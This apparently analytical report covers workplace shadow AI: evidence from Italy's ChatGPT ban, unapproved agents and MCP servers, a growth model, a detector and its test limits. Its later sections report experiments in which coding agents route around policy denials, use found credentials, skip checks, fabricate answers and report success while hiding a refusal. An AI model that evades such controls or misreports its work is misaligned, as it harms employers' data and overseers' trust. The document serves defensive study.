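Better causal evidence comes from a national ban. On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the sudden announcement as a natural experiment. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for four working days before the ban and four after it. The comparison group consisted of users in Austria, France and Spain. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

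(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

The second bracket removes changes that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. The remainder is the effect of the ban, if Italian activity would otherwise have changed in the same way as activity elsewhere.

Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on overall output. Users did productive work on GitHub on about 23% of days, and the estimated change was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. However, Italian users became less likely to close issues, which are reported bugs or tasks. Among less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later), output rose by about two percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down with its errors or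 distracting them.

These results measure output, not how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Output could stay the same because everyone evaded the ban, because everyone obeyed it and ChatGPT made little difference to their work, or because people switched to another AI tool, such as GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which remained available. The changes among less experienced users do suggest that the ban stopped some people from using ChatGPT, at least for a few days.

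The evidence for evasion is indirect. In an earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) examined Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. The ban raised Italian searches by 0.52 on Google's 0-to-1 scale of search interest on the first working day, and the effect faded over the next three. The number of people using one type of connection to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by nearly 10% over the week, while standard Tor connections barely changed. A search does not prove that someone installed a VPN or used it to reach ChatGPT, and the later version calls this evidence "tentative".

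The earlier version also reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, but only for software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The broader measures showed no significant fall. The 2024 version replaced that paper, with more users and a different result, so the 50% figure is no longer a good summary of the ban's effect. Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in the productivity of Italian developers. It also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. The two research groups used different samples and measures, and together their results leave even the direction of the overall effect on productivity uncertain.

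An employer's block differs from Italy's. A company can control its own laptops, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. It can also discipline individual employees. But it cannot block ChatGPT on an employee's own phone, so evading its ban may take no technical skill.

*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in 15,299 research papers and found them more often, by 2.2 percentage points, in papers from countries without legal access to it. In a smaller set of 2,220 papers, labelled "Clean", the difference was 2.1 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. Even the result from the larger set does not show that prohibition increases use, since researchers in the two groups of countries may differ in other ways, such as how much help they want with English.

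### A model in which prohibition fails

Canale and Soulis, who developed a detector for unapproved agents, argue that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. They support this with a model of employees' use of personal AI accounts for work, from *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026). In that model, prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline.

The model has five levels of governance, from prohibition to a fully "optimized" programme. The levels differ in how many of seven types of technical control they use, from none at the lowest to all seven at the highest. These controls include software that detects sensitive data leaving the company and web gateways that restrict access to AI sites. One of the model's main outputs is a gap: the share of the protections in existing AI governance frameworks that an employer cannot enforce on personal accounts. Bello and Hastings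 assume that without technical controls only a quarter of this protection is enforceable, which gives a starting gap of 0.77. At each level,

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use).

Prohibition uses none of the seven controls, so its gap is 0.77. The third level uses three, which reduces the gap to about 0.47, and using all seven reduces it to 0.08. Bello and Hastings also tested values from 0.15 to 0.40 in place of the assumed one quarter, and the gap shrank at every step for each value. They acknowledge that the equation guarantees this.

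The finding about prohibition is therefore an assumption of the model. "Prohibition" here means a written ban that no software enforces, and the model uses this same level as its baseline. Bello and Hastings attribute the result to a ban's failure to address employees' reasons for using personal AI, but the equations do not include those reasons. They describe the model as directional, not empirical, and leave testing to future work. The finding also does not count against technical blocks, because web gateways and data controls are among the measures that reduce risk in the model. A company that blocks chatbots on its network and stops uploads of customer data is well above the model's lowest level.

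When Canale and Soulis's own detector finds an agent on someone's computer, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge, but it blocks nothing. Their experiments tested how well the software detects agents, not whether people stop using them after reading the notice.

### The case for blocking

Surveys of people who still break a rule leave out everyone who stopped because of it. Suppose that 450 of a company's 1,000 employees use an unapproved chatbot and the company blocks it. If 300 of them give up and 150 continue on their phones, a survey of the remaining users will show that all of them got around the block, even though the block cut the number of users by two-thirds. The company's network records will overstate the block's effect, because they will show no use at all. To measure the effect, the company could block the tool in some departments a few months before others and anonymously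 survey all staff, before and after the first block, about what they use on any device.

Casual users are probably the easiest to stop. Someone who opens a chatbot out of curiosity may not bother to switch to a phone, particularly if they would have to retype a long document. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that the leaks at Samsung happened after the company lifted an initial ban on ChatGPT, which it banned again soon afterwards. This is consistent with the first ban having kept source code out of ChatGPT, though similar leaks from personal devices might never have come to light.

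Blocking is most justified where a single upload can do serious harm. Bello and Hastings describe an employee at an American community bank who, in 2026, uploaded customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered the incident serious enough to report to the US financial regulator. It then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. The employee had used a personal device and a personal account, so a block on the bank's network might not have stopped the upload. Limiting who can copy customer records off the bank's systems protects those records whichever AI tool someone wants to use.

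A block can also make the rule clear. An employee who sees a message saying the company does not allow a site can no longer claim not to know, and anyone who then looks for a way round the block does so deliberately. This deals with ignorance, the first of the four reasons, more reliably than a policy document that few people read. Some staff would welcome stricter rules. In the Lenovo survey, 70% said stricter policies on employees' use of AI would reassure them that they and their organisation were protected.

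Companies can also combine a restriction with an approved tool. In *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), software firms in safety-critical fields such as cars and aviation banned the use of chatbots to write code, but some allowed them for tasks such as emails. These firms preferred to host a chatbot themselves or to buy one that gave them access to employees' prompts. They kept the prompts in case they needed them later, but did not actively check them against the policy.

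## What changes when the unapproved tool is an agent?

An employee who pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot discloses that list. An unapproved agent on the same laptop can open any file the employee can open, run programs, install software and use the employee's accounts with other services. It can also leave behind scripts and servers that keep running after the employee deletes the agent.

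### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a sales analyst installs an unapproved agent and asks it for a summary of new orders every Monday. The agent writes a script, schedules it, and installs an MCP server to query the customer database. The analyst chose the agent, but nobody approved the script, the schedule or the server, and she may not know they exist. If she removes the agent, the script will still run every Monday under her account.

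Canale and Soulis call the agent first-order shadow IT, because an employee adopted it. They call what it leaves behind second-order shadow IT, which can be scripts, automations, software packages, cloud resources or MCP servers. Some of these are agentic too, such as a script that runs every Monday, uses a language model to choose which customers to contact, and then emails them. Such a script might create further scripts that nobody asked for, which would be third-order shadow IT. Unapproved chatbots are only first-order, since an employee has to adopt each one.

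Many MCP servers need only a one-line command or a snippet pasted into an AI application's settings, according to *The MCP Debrief* from Pluto Security, a company that sells software for finding and controlling such tools. The command may download a stranger's program and run it with the user's privileges, including access to files and stored credentials, even though to the user it seems like switching on a plug-in. If that program is malicious, the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model with prompt injection, because the code is already running.

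The agent's actions also appear under the employee's name. If the analyst's agent changes a customer record, the database log will probably show that she changed it. An employer who does not know about the agent has no reason to doubt the log.

Agents also make it cheaper to build a tool than to find and buy one, at least for small jobs. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents said their employer had decided not to buy some software because staff could build their own with coding agents. The evidence on speed is mixed. In one controlled experiment, AI assistance made programmers 55.8% faster at a well-defined task, but in a randomised trial, early-2025 tools made experienced developers 19% slower on code they knew well. That slowdown has little bearing on the sales analyst, who could not have written her script herself and only needs it to be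 good enough.

### Agents and MCP servers on workplace machines

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that just over half of developers (50.8%) had installed an MCP server. Many also used several AI coding environments, with 43% running at least two and 37% at least three. Snyk, which sells security software to developers, took the figures from anonymised scans of their machines. Of the developers with MCP servers, one in 12 had a problem that the scan rated high or critical, which is a warning about the set-up, not a record of an attack.

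These figures do not show how many of the servers lacked approval. Snyk writes that servers "may be" installed outside the employer's central inventory, but Canale and Soulis report this possibility as a finding of the scans. The sample covers only developers, presumably those whose employers use or are trying Snyk's products. Snyk also had a commercial reason to publish the figures, since it announced a product for controlling MCP servers and agents on the same day (Snyk, 2026). That announcement gives a more exact sample size of nearly 9,700 environments.

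The variety of servers may be a bigger problem for employers than their number. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) counts 4,524 unique server configurations in the same data, nearly one for each of the about 4,900 developers who had a server. Some of these are probably the same server with different settings, but an employer that reviews the ten most popular servers is still likely to miss a large share.

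Pluto Security's records cover employees in general, not just developers. The median organisation had 288 distinct MCP servers on its machines, and the median machine had three. Among machines with any server, 57% ran one locally and 86% connected to a remote one. In four customer environments, the number of distinct servers grew by 72% to 98% from May to August 2026. Pluto Security also says most servers were "never reviewed again" after installation, but it gives no figure.

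Agents are common too. The *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) uses data from customers of Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software. Among these customers, the share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December 2025 to 60.5% in May 2026, then fell to 55.5% in June. Outside coding, the number of people using the desktop applications Claude Desktop, ChatGPT Desktop and Microsoft Copilot grew by 43.2% between January and June. All of that growth came from Claude Desktop, as the other two lost users. These counts include approved use and people who open a desktop application only to chat.

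Only one of the vendor counts deals with approval. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* covers a report by the security company Reco, which found that 80% of the AI tools in its records, including browser extensions and MCP servers, were "ungoverned". By comparison, organisations had authorised 79% of all their online business applications. The 80% is a share of tools, so a server that one developer tried for an afternoon counts as much as a chatbot that the whole company uses. The figure could be accurate even if most employees used approved tools nearly all the time.

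In CSIRO interviews with Australian infrastructure operators, by contrast, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found shadow AI at almost every organisation but no evidence that anyone was using unapproved agents. Participants described people typing questions and reading the answers. But the interviews ended in April 2026, and managers who could not see chatbot use on personal devices were unlikely to notice a script that an employee's agent had scheduled.

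Agents and MCP servers are now common on developers' machines and are spreading to other staff, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many are unapproved.

### A model of growth

Canale and Soulis (November 2026) argue that agents could change how fast shadow IT grows. In their model of older shadow IT, employees adopt tools, the employer finds some, people abandon others, and the total levels off once everyone inclined to adopt has done so. With agents, they model the number of unapproved items as

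X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t).

The symbols mean the following.

- X(t) is the number of unapproved scripts, automations, servers and similar items in the organisation in month t.
- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent in that month.
- ρ is the number of items that each of these employees creates per month through an agent.
- δ is the share of existing items that disappear each month, because the employer retires them or because people abandon them.
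- φ is the share of items that are themselves agentic.
- σ is the number of new items that each agentic item creates per month without a person's involvement.

Each month the organisation loses δX items. The agentic ones number φX, and each adds σ more, which makes σφX new items. Employees add ρA. If all N employees use an agent, the total stops changing when losses equal gains:

δX = σφX + ρN, which gives X = ρN / (δ − σφ).

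This has a positive solution only if δ is larger than σφ. If the two are equal, the agentic items replace exactly what disappears, and the total rises by ρN every month without limit. If

σφ > δ,

the existing items multiply faster than they disappear, and growth is exponential. It would then continue even if every employee stopped using agents, because the first term of the equation no longer needs the second.

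Canale and Soulis illustrate this with ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10. Under full adoption and with δ = 0.15, the total settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee, ten times the level in their example of shadow IT without agents. With δ = 0.05, existing items multiply by 1 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.05 each month. This 5% growth alone would double the stock in a little over 14 months, and employees also add new items.

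The final level is very sensitive to δ near the threshold. With the same ρ and σφ, lowering δ from 0.15 to 0.12 raises the final level from 10 items per employee to 25, and lowering δ to 0.11 raises it to 50. In the early months, a company also can't tell from its total alone whether growth will level off. If all its employees started using agents at once, from a stock of zero, it would have about 4.6 items per employee after a year with δ = 0.15 and 8.0 with δ = 0.05, which is rapid growth in both cases.

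Canale and Soulis chose these values to illustrate the equation, and they do not claim that any organisation is near the threshold. Nobody knows whether one is, because σ has never been measured. If a fifth of all items are agentic, σφ reaches 0.10 only when each agentic item produces a new, lasting item every two months without anyone asking for it. That rate may be far too high for a script that only sorts email and too low for an agent whose job is to build automations.

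Pluto Security's figures can't be used to estimate σ. The number of MCP servers grew by 72% to 98% over three months, or roughly 20% to 25% a month, well above the 5% in the example. But this may have happened because more employees began using agents or because each employee added more servers, and both are part of ρA. MCP servers are also not usually agentic. Measuring σ would require records of which program created each item and whether a person had requested it.

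The model is also linear, so it always produces exponential growth above the threshold. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a real organisation would run into limits, such as its computing budget or a shortage of useful tasks. The model is more useful as a list of things an employer can change. Approved alternatives lower A. Least privilege and allowlists of MCP servers lower ρ and σ, a policy on automations lowers φ, and deliberate retirement raises δ.

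Retirement depends on finding the items first. Canale and Soulis argue that employers find few of them today, and cite a claim that security programmes see "roughly a third" of their organisation's AI. It comes from a press release, Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026). Snyk did not measure what security teams know. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains the calculation. Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to 3,044 customer accounts and found 0.080 AI models per repository, against 0.241 AI components of every kind:

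0.080 / 0.241 ≈ 0.33.

The one-third figure is therefore the share of components that are models. It equals the share a security team can see only if the team lists every model and nothing else. The scan also covered code in repositories, much of it presumably approved, and did not cover agents on laptops. Employers may well overlook most of their unapproved agents, but this figure is not evidence that they do.

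### Why activity alone does not identify an agent

Many employers keep an inventory of the software on their machines. It will list an installed commercial agent, but a home-made agent can be a short script that runs in a general-purpose program such as Python. The inventory then shows only Python, which many harmless scripts also use.

Security software often catches unknown malware by its activity. Agents have a recognisable pattern of keeping a connection to a remote service and running commands on the machine between messages, but ordinary development work looks much the same. Installing a package, for instance, can involve downloading files over an encrypted connection while running the publisher's set-up commands.

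Canale and Soulis make this precise with what they call behavioural twins, two running programs that behave identically but have different identities. Behaviour includes which programs a program starts and when it connects, while identity includes its product name and the services it contacts. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for both twins. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

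In one pair of their tests, the same Python script runs twice. It contacts the AI company Anthropic's service the first time and a public index of Python packages the second. The timing and commands are identical, so only the service it contacts distinguishes the imitation agent from a routine script.

The argument is sound, but exact matches are less common outside a test. A real agent waits while a model generates its answer piece by piece, then acts on it, and a detector could look for that timing pattern. Canale and Soulis accept this and cite researchers who identified particular agents from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. Such methods require equipment on the network path and give a probability rather than the name of a program and its user.

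A shadow AI detector that recognized every agent would still have to identify the product or service involved. Approval depends on the employer's list, and an approved agent may do exactly the same things as an unapproved one.

Identity alone is not enough either, because a connection to a model provider could come from a chat application that never touches the user's files. Agent Detector, built by Canale and Soulis, therefore combines identity with behaviour. Its main rule for home-made agents looks for a program that contacts a known AI service and also starts a command shell or another script. The detector identifies the service from Windows' record of recently contacted names, or from network addresses that a provider reserves for its AI service. It also checks for installed products, configuration files and traces of past use, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services.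 It does not read prompts or the contents of files.

### Testing the detector

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads, and repeated everything five times. The synthetic agents had no model behind them. They ran harmless commands while contacting real AI services with an invalid key, so the services refused each request. The AI components were AI software that is not an agent by itself, such as an MCP server running alone. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary development tasks and a harmless script that an earlier version of the detector had wrongly flagged.

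For comparison, they applied three simpler methods to the same programs. A result counts here if it appeared in most of the five runs, under an ordinary user account.

| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script with an encrypted connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 |
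| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Agent Detector also found all three components in every run. Both activity rules falsely flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument, and also flagged an ordinary package installation. The list of names was bound to score zero because none of the synthetic agents was a known product.

Agent Detector's 12 out of 12 result includes two agents that it found in only three of the five runs, so it succeeded in 56 of 60 individual attempts. When run with administrator rights, which is closer to how an employer would run it, it found 11 of the 12 and missed one that was active only part of the time.

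Canale and Soulis had also corrected the software after seeing earlier results on the same tests. One correction removed the false alarm about the ninth workload, and another let the detector find four agents it had missed. That leaves eight agents and eight benign workloads that did not prompt a correction. Nine workloads are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of office computing, which they are not, zero alarms out of nine would be compatible with a true rate of about one in three.

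The false-alarm rate matters because the scan is meant to run every hour. At a company with 1,000 laptops and an eight-hour day, a false alarm in 1% of scans would produce 80 mistaken notices a day.

The detector's main weakness was timing. In the tests, scans began seconds after each agent started, when the evidence is freshest. For some AI services, the detector can identify a connection for only a few minutes, so an hourly scan will often come too late. When Canale and Soulis scanned the part-time agent at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times (38%). The detector also missed the agent in all three situations they tested where they expected it to fail. They do not present the detector as a defence against someone determined to hide an agent.

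A catalogue also goes out of date. An earlier version reported traces of a tool that was absent from the first author's workstation, because the tool's maker had begun using the same folder for another product. The detector later classified that tool and eight other real tools correctly. A larger problem is that the catalogue of 39 tools omits OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw spread rapidly after its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but until someone adds it to the catalogue, only the general rules can detect it.

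Agents can easily leave unapproved items behind, as an accident during the tests showed. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run the experiments. In a first attempt, Agent Detector correctly attributed an MCP server from one of the tests to that coding agent, because the agent had indirectly started it. Canale and Soulis then changed the set-up so that this would not distort the results.

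A more basic limit on using Agent Detector to raise δ is that it looks for AI, while X in the growth model includes every unapproved item. If the sales analyst's Monday script only queries a database and contacts no model, it looks like harmless automation, which the detector should ignore. Finding her agent may lead the employer to the script, but only if someone asks what else the agent created. Scheduled tasks and stored credentials therefore need their own review.

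### Notify the user or block the agent?

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window on the employee's screen that lists each tool, marks it as approved or not, and provides a link to the employer's AI policy and a contact address. The employee has to tick a box before closing the window. The detector records the acknowledgement and shows the notice again at every scan until the agent is gone.

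Canale and Soulis give three reasons for not blocking. First, they expect blocks to push agents onto devices and services where the employer can see even less. Second, they think most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the policy, so a notice naming an approved alternative could be enough. Third, employers already have software that can refuse to start a program or close a connection, and a detector can supply that software with evidence.

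The first reason is plausible but untested for agents. The second is the most convincing, since surveys find that many employees do not know which tools their employer allows. The third mainly concerns which product should do the blocking, so an employer could accept it and still block a great deal.

It would also be reckless to let this detector end programs automatically instead of showing a notice, because nobody has measured its false alarm rate on a real workforce. A mistaken block could stop a build halfway through, while a mistaken notice takes a developer a few seconds to read.

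But waiting is riskier with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot receives nothing more until the employee types again, while an agent can continue its task with the notice still on the screen. If scans are hourly, the agent may have been running for most of an hour before the notice appears. The notice also relies on the employee to act. Someone who finds the agent useful can tick the box every hour, and will probably stop reading the notice after a few days.

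Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security products would find unmanaged agents on Windows machines and let administrators block them, beginning with OpenClaw. According to Microsoft's documentation, the preview covers only devices that the employer manages through Microsoft's Intune service. Canale and Soulis describe a later version that detects several more named agents but still blocks only one. The scans are silent, so employees do not learn that the employer has found an agent unless someone tells them. A list of named products also does not protect against an agent that an employee wrote at home.

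The better choice probably depends on the machine. On a marketing assistant's laptop, a notice followed by a conversation may be enough. On a computer that holds the passwords to a company's live systems, an unapproved agent could do serious damage before anyone reads a notice, so it makes sense to block every program the employer has not approved. The employer then doesn't need to recognise which programs are agents, although an approved program such as Python can still run a home-made one.

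Notifying people does not settle whether the monitoring is acceptable. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly findings together form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Under European data protection law, an employer would normally justify the monitoring by its legitimate interest in security, because employees are rarely free to refuse consent. Ticking the box does not count as consent. French employers must tell staff about a monitoring device before it collects information about them, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

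Canale and Soulis suggest that the employer first inform and consult its staff, then have the detector report findings for a few weeks without showing notices. This trial would give the first real false alarm rate and a first estimate of how many employees run unapproved agents. To test whether the notices work, the employer could then turn them on for half of the machines and compare how many agents remain in each half a month later.

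## Do agents react to a blocked tool as employees do?

Agents react to a blocked tool somewhat as employees do. They often replace it with another, but how often depends heavily on the model and on how clear the refusal makes it that the action is forbidden. The main difference is that an agent cannot switch to a personal phone, so whoever runs it can block the alternatives too.

### The argument from shadow AI

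The case for expecting the same behaviour has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People under pressure to finish a task replace a forbidden tool with another.
2. Developers train agents to finish tasks.
3. So an agent that meets a refusal will look for another route.

The first premise is true of some people. In the surveys on bans, between a third and a half of employees said they would keep using AI anyway.

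Some evidence supports the second. According to Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in its model Kimi K3, possibly a result of training on long tasks. Some tests also reward persistence. *From Denial to Detour*, by Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark that marks an agent correct if it responds to an access error by switching to an equivalent tool. Switching tools is a good response to a technical fault, but a bad one if the error means the agent is not allowed access.

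*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) explains why agents can easily substitute one action for another. They work towards a goal, not through a fixed series of steps, so when one step fails they may retry it, choose another tool or make a new plan. For example, if an agent has to scan a report before uploading it and the scanner is down, it could still deliver the report by using a different scanner, or by skipping the scan and losing the protection it provides.

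Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that an agent's tendency to finish a task outweigh whatever it has learned about respecting refusals, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

### Overeager behaviour

Developers call an agent overeager when it pursues the user's goal beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature of the company's coding agent, distinguishes overeagerness from three other causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model with its own goal. An overeager agent has understood the request and is trying to help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overeagerness as an authorisation problem, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it.

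Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A classifier blocked the attempt, and the software asked the user what to do. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In a third, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it without the check.

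An employee in a hurry might do any of these things, but only the third case resembles an employee getting round a control. In the first two, an upload failed and a login did not work. These are closer to technical faults than to a company ban, because nobody had clearly forbidden anything.

Anthropic chose these cases to show what its product is meant to block, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of oversight in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. Many of the sessions may have contained no refusal, so these rates could greatly understate how often agents do such things after one. The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* tests whether agents with a legitimate task take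 a shortcut that violates policy. This was rare overall, but the rate reached 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Agents also show overeager behaviour when nothing blocks them. When Lim and Neo had simulated users only ask questions, such as why some code was slow, three coding models still changed files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions per model.

### How often agents stop, ask or substitute

Three experiments from November 2026 put an obstacle in front of agents and left another route open.

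Lian and colleagues gave nine low-cost models simulated office and programming tasks in which the first tool call failed but a second tool could produce the same result. The error message cited either a company policy forbidding the action or a technical fault. Some messages included a recovery hint, a sentence suggesting another tool. Developers often write such hints to help agents work around faults.

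Lim and Neo had three models each continue 100 real coding sessions, while another language model simulated the user and the tools' output. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran three coding agents on small projects where a service refused a request and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use".

| Study | What the agent met | How often it took or tried the other route |
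|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Technical fault | 17–67% of runs, depending on the model |
| Lian and colleagues | Policy denial | 3–30% |
| Lian and colleagues | Policy denial with a recovery hint | 3–100% |
| Lim and Neo | Read-only file | 87–94% |
| Lim and Neo | Read-only file and a written rule against changing it | 0–13% |
| Lim and Neo | Rejected login, with a colleague's credentials nearby | 1–6% |
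| Dhuri | Refused request, with the other route marked as forbidden | 2 of 45 runs |

All nine models in Lian and colleagues' study switched tools less often after a denial than after a fault, so they did respond to the reason for a failure. But they treated a failure with no stated reason much like a fault, which probably explains the results for the read-only file. Without a written rule, a model could take the file's setting for a mistake that needed fixing. Once the project's instructions prohibited the change, two of the three models stopped completely, and Kimi K3 continued in 13 of 100 sessions.

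The low figure for a colleague's credentials is less reassuring than it looks, because in some sessions the agent never came across them. In another of Dhuri's tests, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model found and used a broad credential in 9 of 15 runs. The other two agents never used one.

Recovery hints had the largest effect on how the models responded to denials, raising the substitution rate to between 46% and 100% for seven of the nine models. The danger of the action made little difference. With a hint, the models got past 62% of denials for high-risk actions, such as disabling multi-factor authentication, and 48% of denials for low-risk ones. The two models that resisted hints also recovered less often from real faults. Such hints already appear in practice. Lian and colleagues found that at least 62 of 403 different denial messages in public policy files for Google's coding agent Gemini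 CLI pointed to another way to continue, though most of this advice was harmless.

Agents also stop and ask. In Dhuri's study, agents stopped and reported the refused request in 44 of 45 runs, and when the shortcut was destructive, they asked a person first in 28 of 45. This is the best evidence against the argument from shadow AI, but the study was small and ran each combination of agent, project and instructions only once. It also explicitly labeled the forbidden route, and real ones often have no such label.

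An agent may also invent the result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models on tasks in which a file or other resource returned a "permission denied" error. In 78.1% of runs the agent reported that it had failed or gave no answer, and in 15.3% it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. An employer that looks only for forbidden tool calls would miss such answers.

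Inability probably explains some of that honest failure. The test normally prevented agents from repairing the permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed repairs, the share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 0% to 4.2% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. A weak agent may stop because it can't find another route, so its good record is weak evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

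Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, found little sign that blocked agents give up. They restricted network access, files and privileges for 12 coding agents without telling the agents. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In 200 runs of one model on two tasks, the researchers attributed 97% of the added cost to building workarounds.

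However, an agent can work around a blocked tool without violating a rule. The restrictions remained in force, and agents could solve most tasks by permitted means, such as building a program they could not download. An employer would usually want an agent to do this. The same persistence is harmful only when it produces the result the employer meant to forbid.

### An agent has only the connections it is given

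An employee who cannot open a chatbot at work can use a phone or a home network, which the employer does not control. An agent acts only through the tools, credentials and connections in its environment, so in principle software can check every call. When Lian and colleagues gave the models no second tool, none of them reached the denied result in any run.

Another test used an agent with real file-handling software. The user asked it to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night, although company policy prohibited putting the list there. One version of the policy blocked only the most obvious tool. When the refusal included a recovery hint, GPT-4o-mini put the file in the folder in 9 of 10 runs, compared with none without the hint. Two newer models did so in 21 of 40 runs without meeting a refusal, because they started with a tool that the rule did not cover.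 A second version blocked every tool that could write to the folder. No file arrived in any of 60 runs, although the agents kept trying.

This advantage depends on the employer controlling the agent's environment, so it does not extend to unapproved agents on employees' laptops. Employees can also work around an approved agent. If it refuses to send a file to a vendor, the employee who gave it the task may send the file another way, such as by phone, and the argument from shadow AI then applies to the employee.

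### Sanctions, instructions and persistence

An employer can explain a rule to employees once and discipline those who break it. Nobody can discipline an agent in that sense, but its developer can change its behaviour through training, and the employer can change it through instructions, which reach every copy at once.

Agents vary widely in how well they obey instructions, though. Lian and colleagues told four models not to reach a denied result by another route. In runs with a recovery hint, this instruction lowered the rate at which models got past denials of high-risk actions from 63% to 39%, but GPT-4o-mini still got past 85% of them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested notices asking automated agents to leave a server. Four of five models obeyed in 55% to 100% of the runs where they received the notice. A halt message sent in the middle of a task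 was less effective. Two older OpenAI models ignored it in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80%.

Newer models are not reliably more obedient. When the denial included a hint, the older Kimi K2.6 substituted in 88% of Lian and colleagues' runs and Kimi K3 in 17%, but the newest OpenAI model they tested still substituted in 75%. An employer that switches models may change overnight how all its agents respond to refusals, whereas a workforce's habits change gradually.

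Agents can also try many routes quickly. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit the network restriction recorded an average of 10.5 refusals, although these could include repeats of the same request. One of Lim and Neo's runs tried six different workarounds. Suppose that each new route has a 2% chance of being open, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is open is

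1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

With 50 routes, the probability is 64%. Real gaps are not independent, but a gap that an employee would probably never find becomes a greater risk when an agent can search for it in minutes.

Persistence also makes an agent easier to notice. A company's logs show nothing when an employee switches to a private phone, but they can record every refused call an agent makes. In Anthropic's coding agent, each refusal comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person. If no one is available, it ends the session.

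A limit on refusals does not help if the agent's second attempt succeeds. In all nine runs in which GPT-4o-mini got past the refusal and delivered the customer list, it told the user that the task had succeeded and did not mention the refusal. Many employees hide their use of AI too, but here anyone who compared the calls in the log would find a refused one followed by a permitted one.

### Refusals that leave no way to finish

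One lesson from shadow AI does carry over to agents, namely that a refusal without a usable alternative invites them to find a substitute. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, 14.4% of runs met at least one refusal when the task's standard solution still worked, compared with 67.8% when no solution was permitted. The comparison is suggestive at best, since a task that requires a forbidden action will produce more refusals. None of these experiments tested whether an approved alternative makes agents less likely to take a forbidden route.

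The usual remedy for employees is a notice that names an approved tool, but it needs more care with agents. GPT-4o-mini reached the vendor's folder with a tool that neither the refusal nor the hint had named. The model seems to have treated the hint as a sign that the goal was still achievable. A refusal should therefore include an alternative only if that alternative leads to a different, permitted result, such as a request for a manager's approval. Otherwise it should include an instruction to stop and report.

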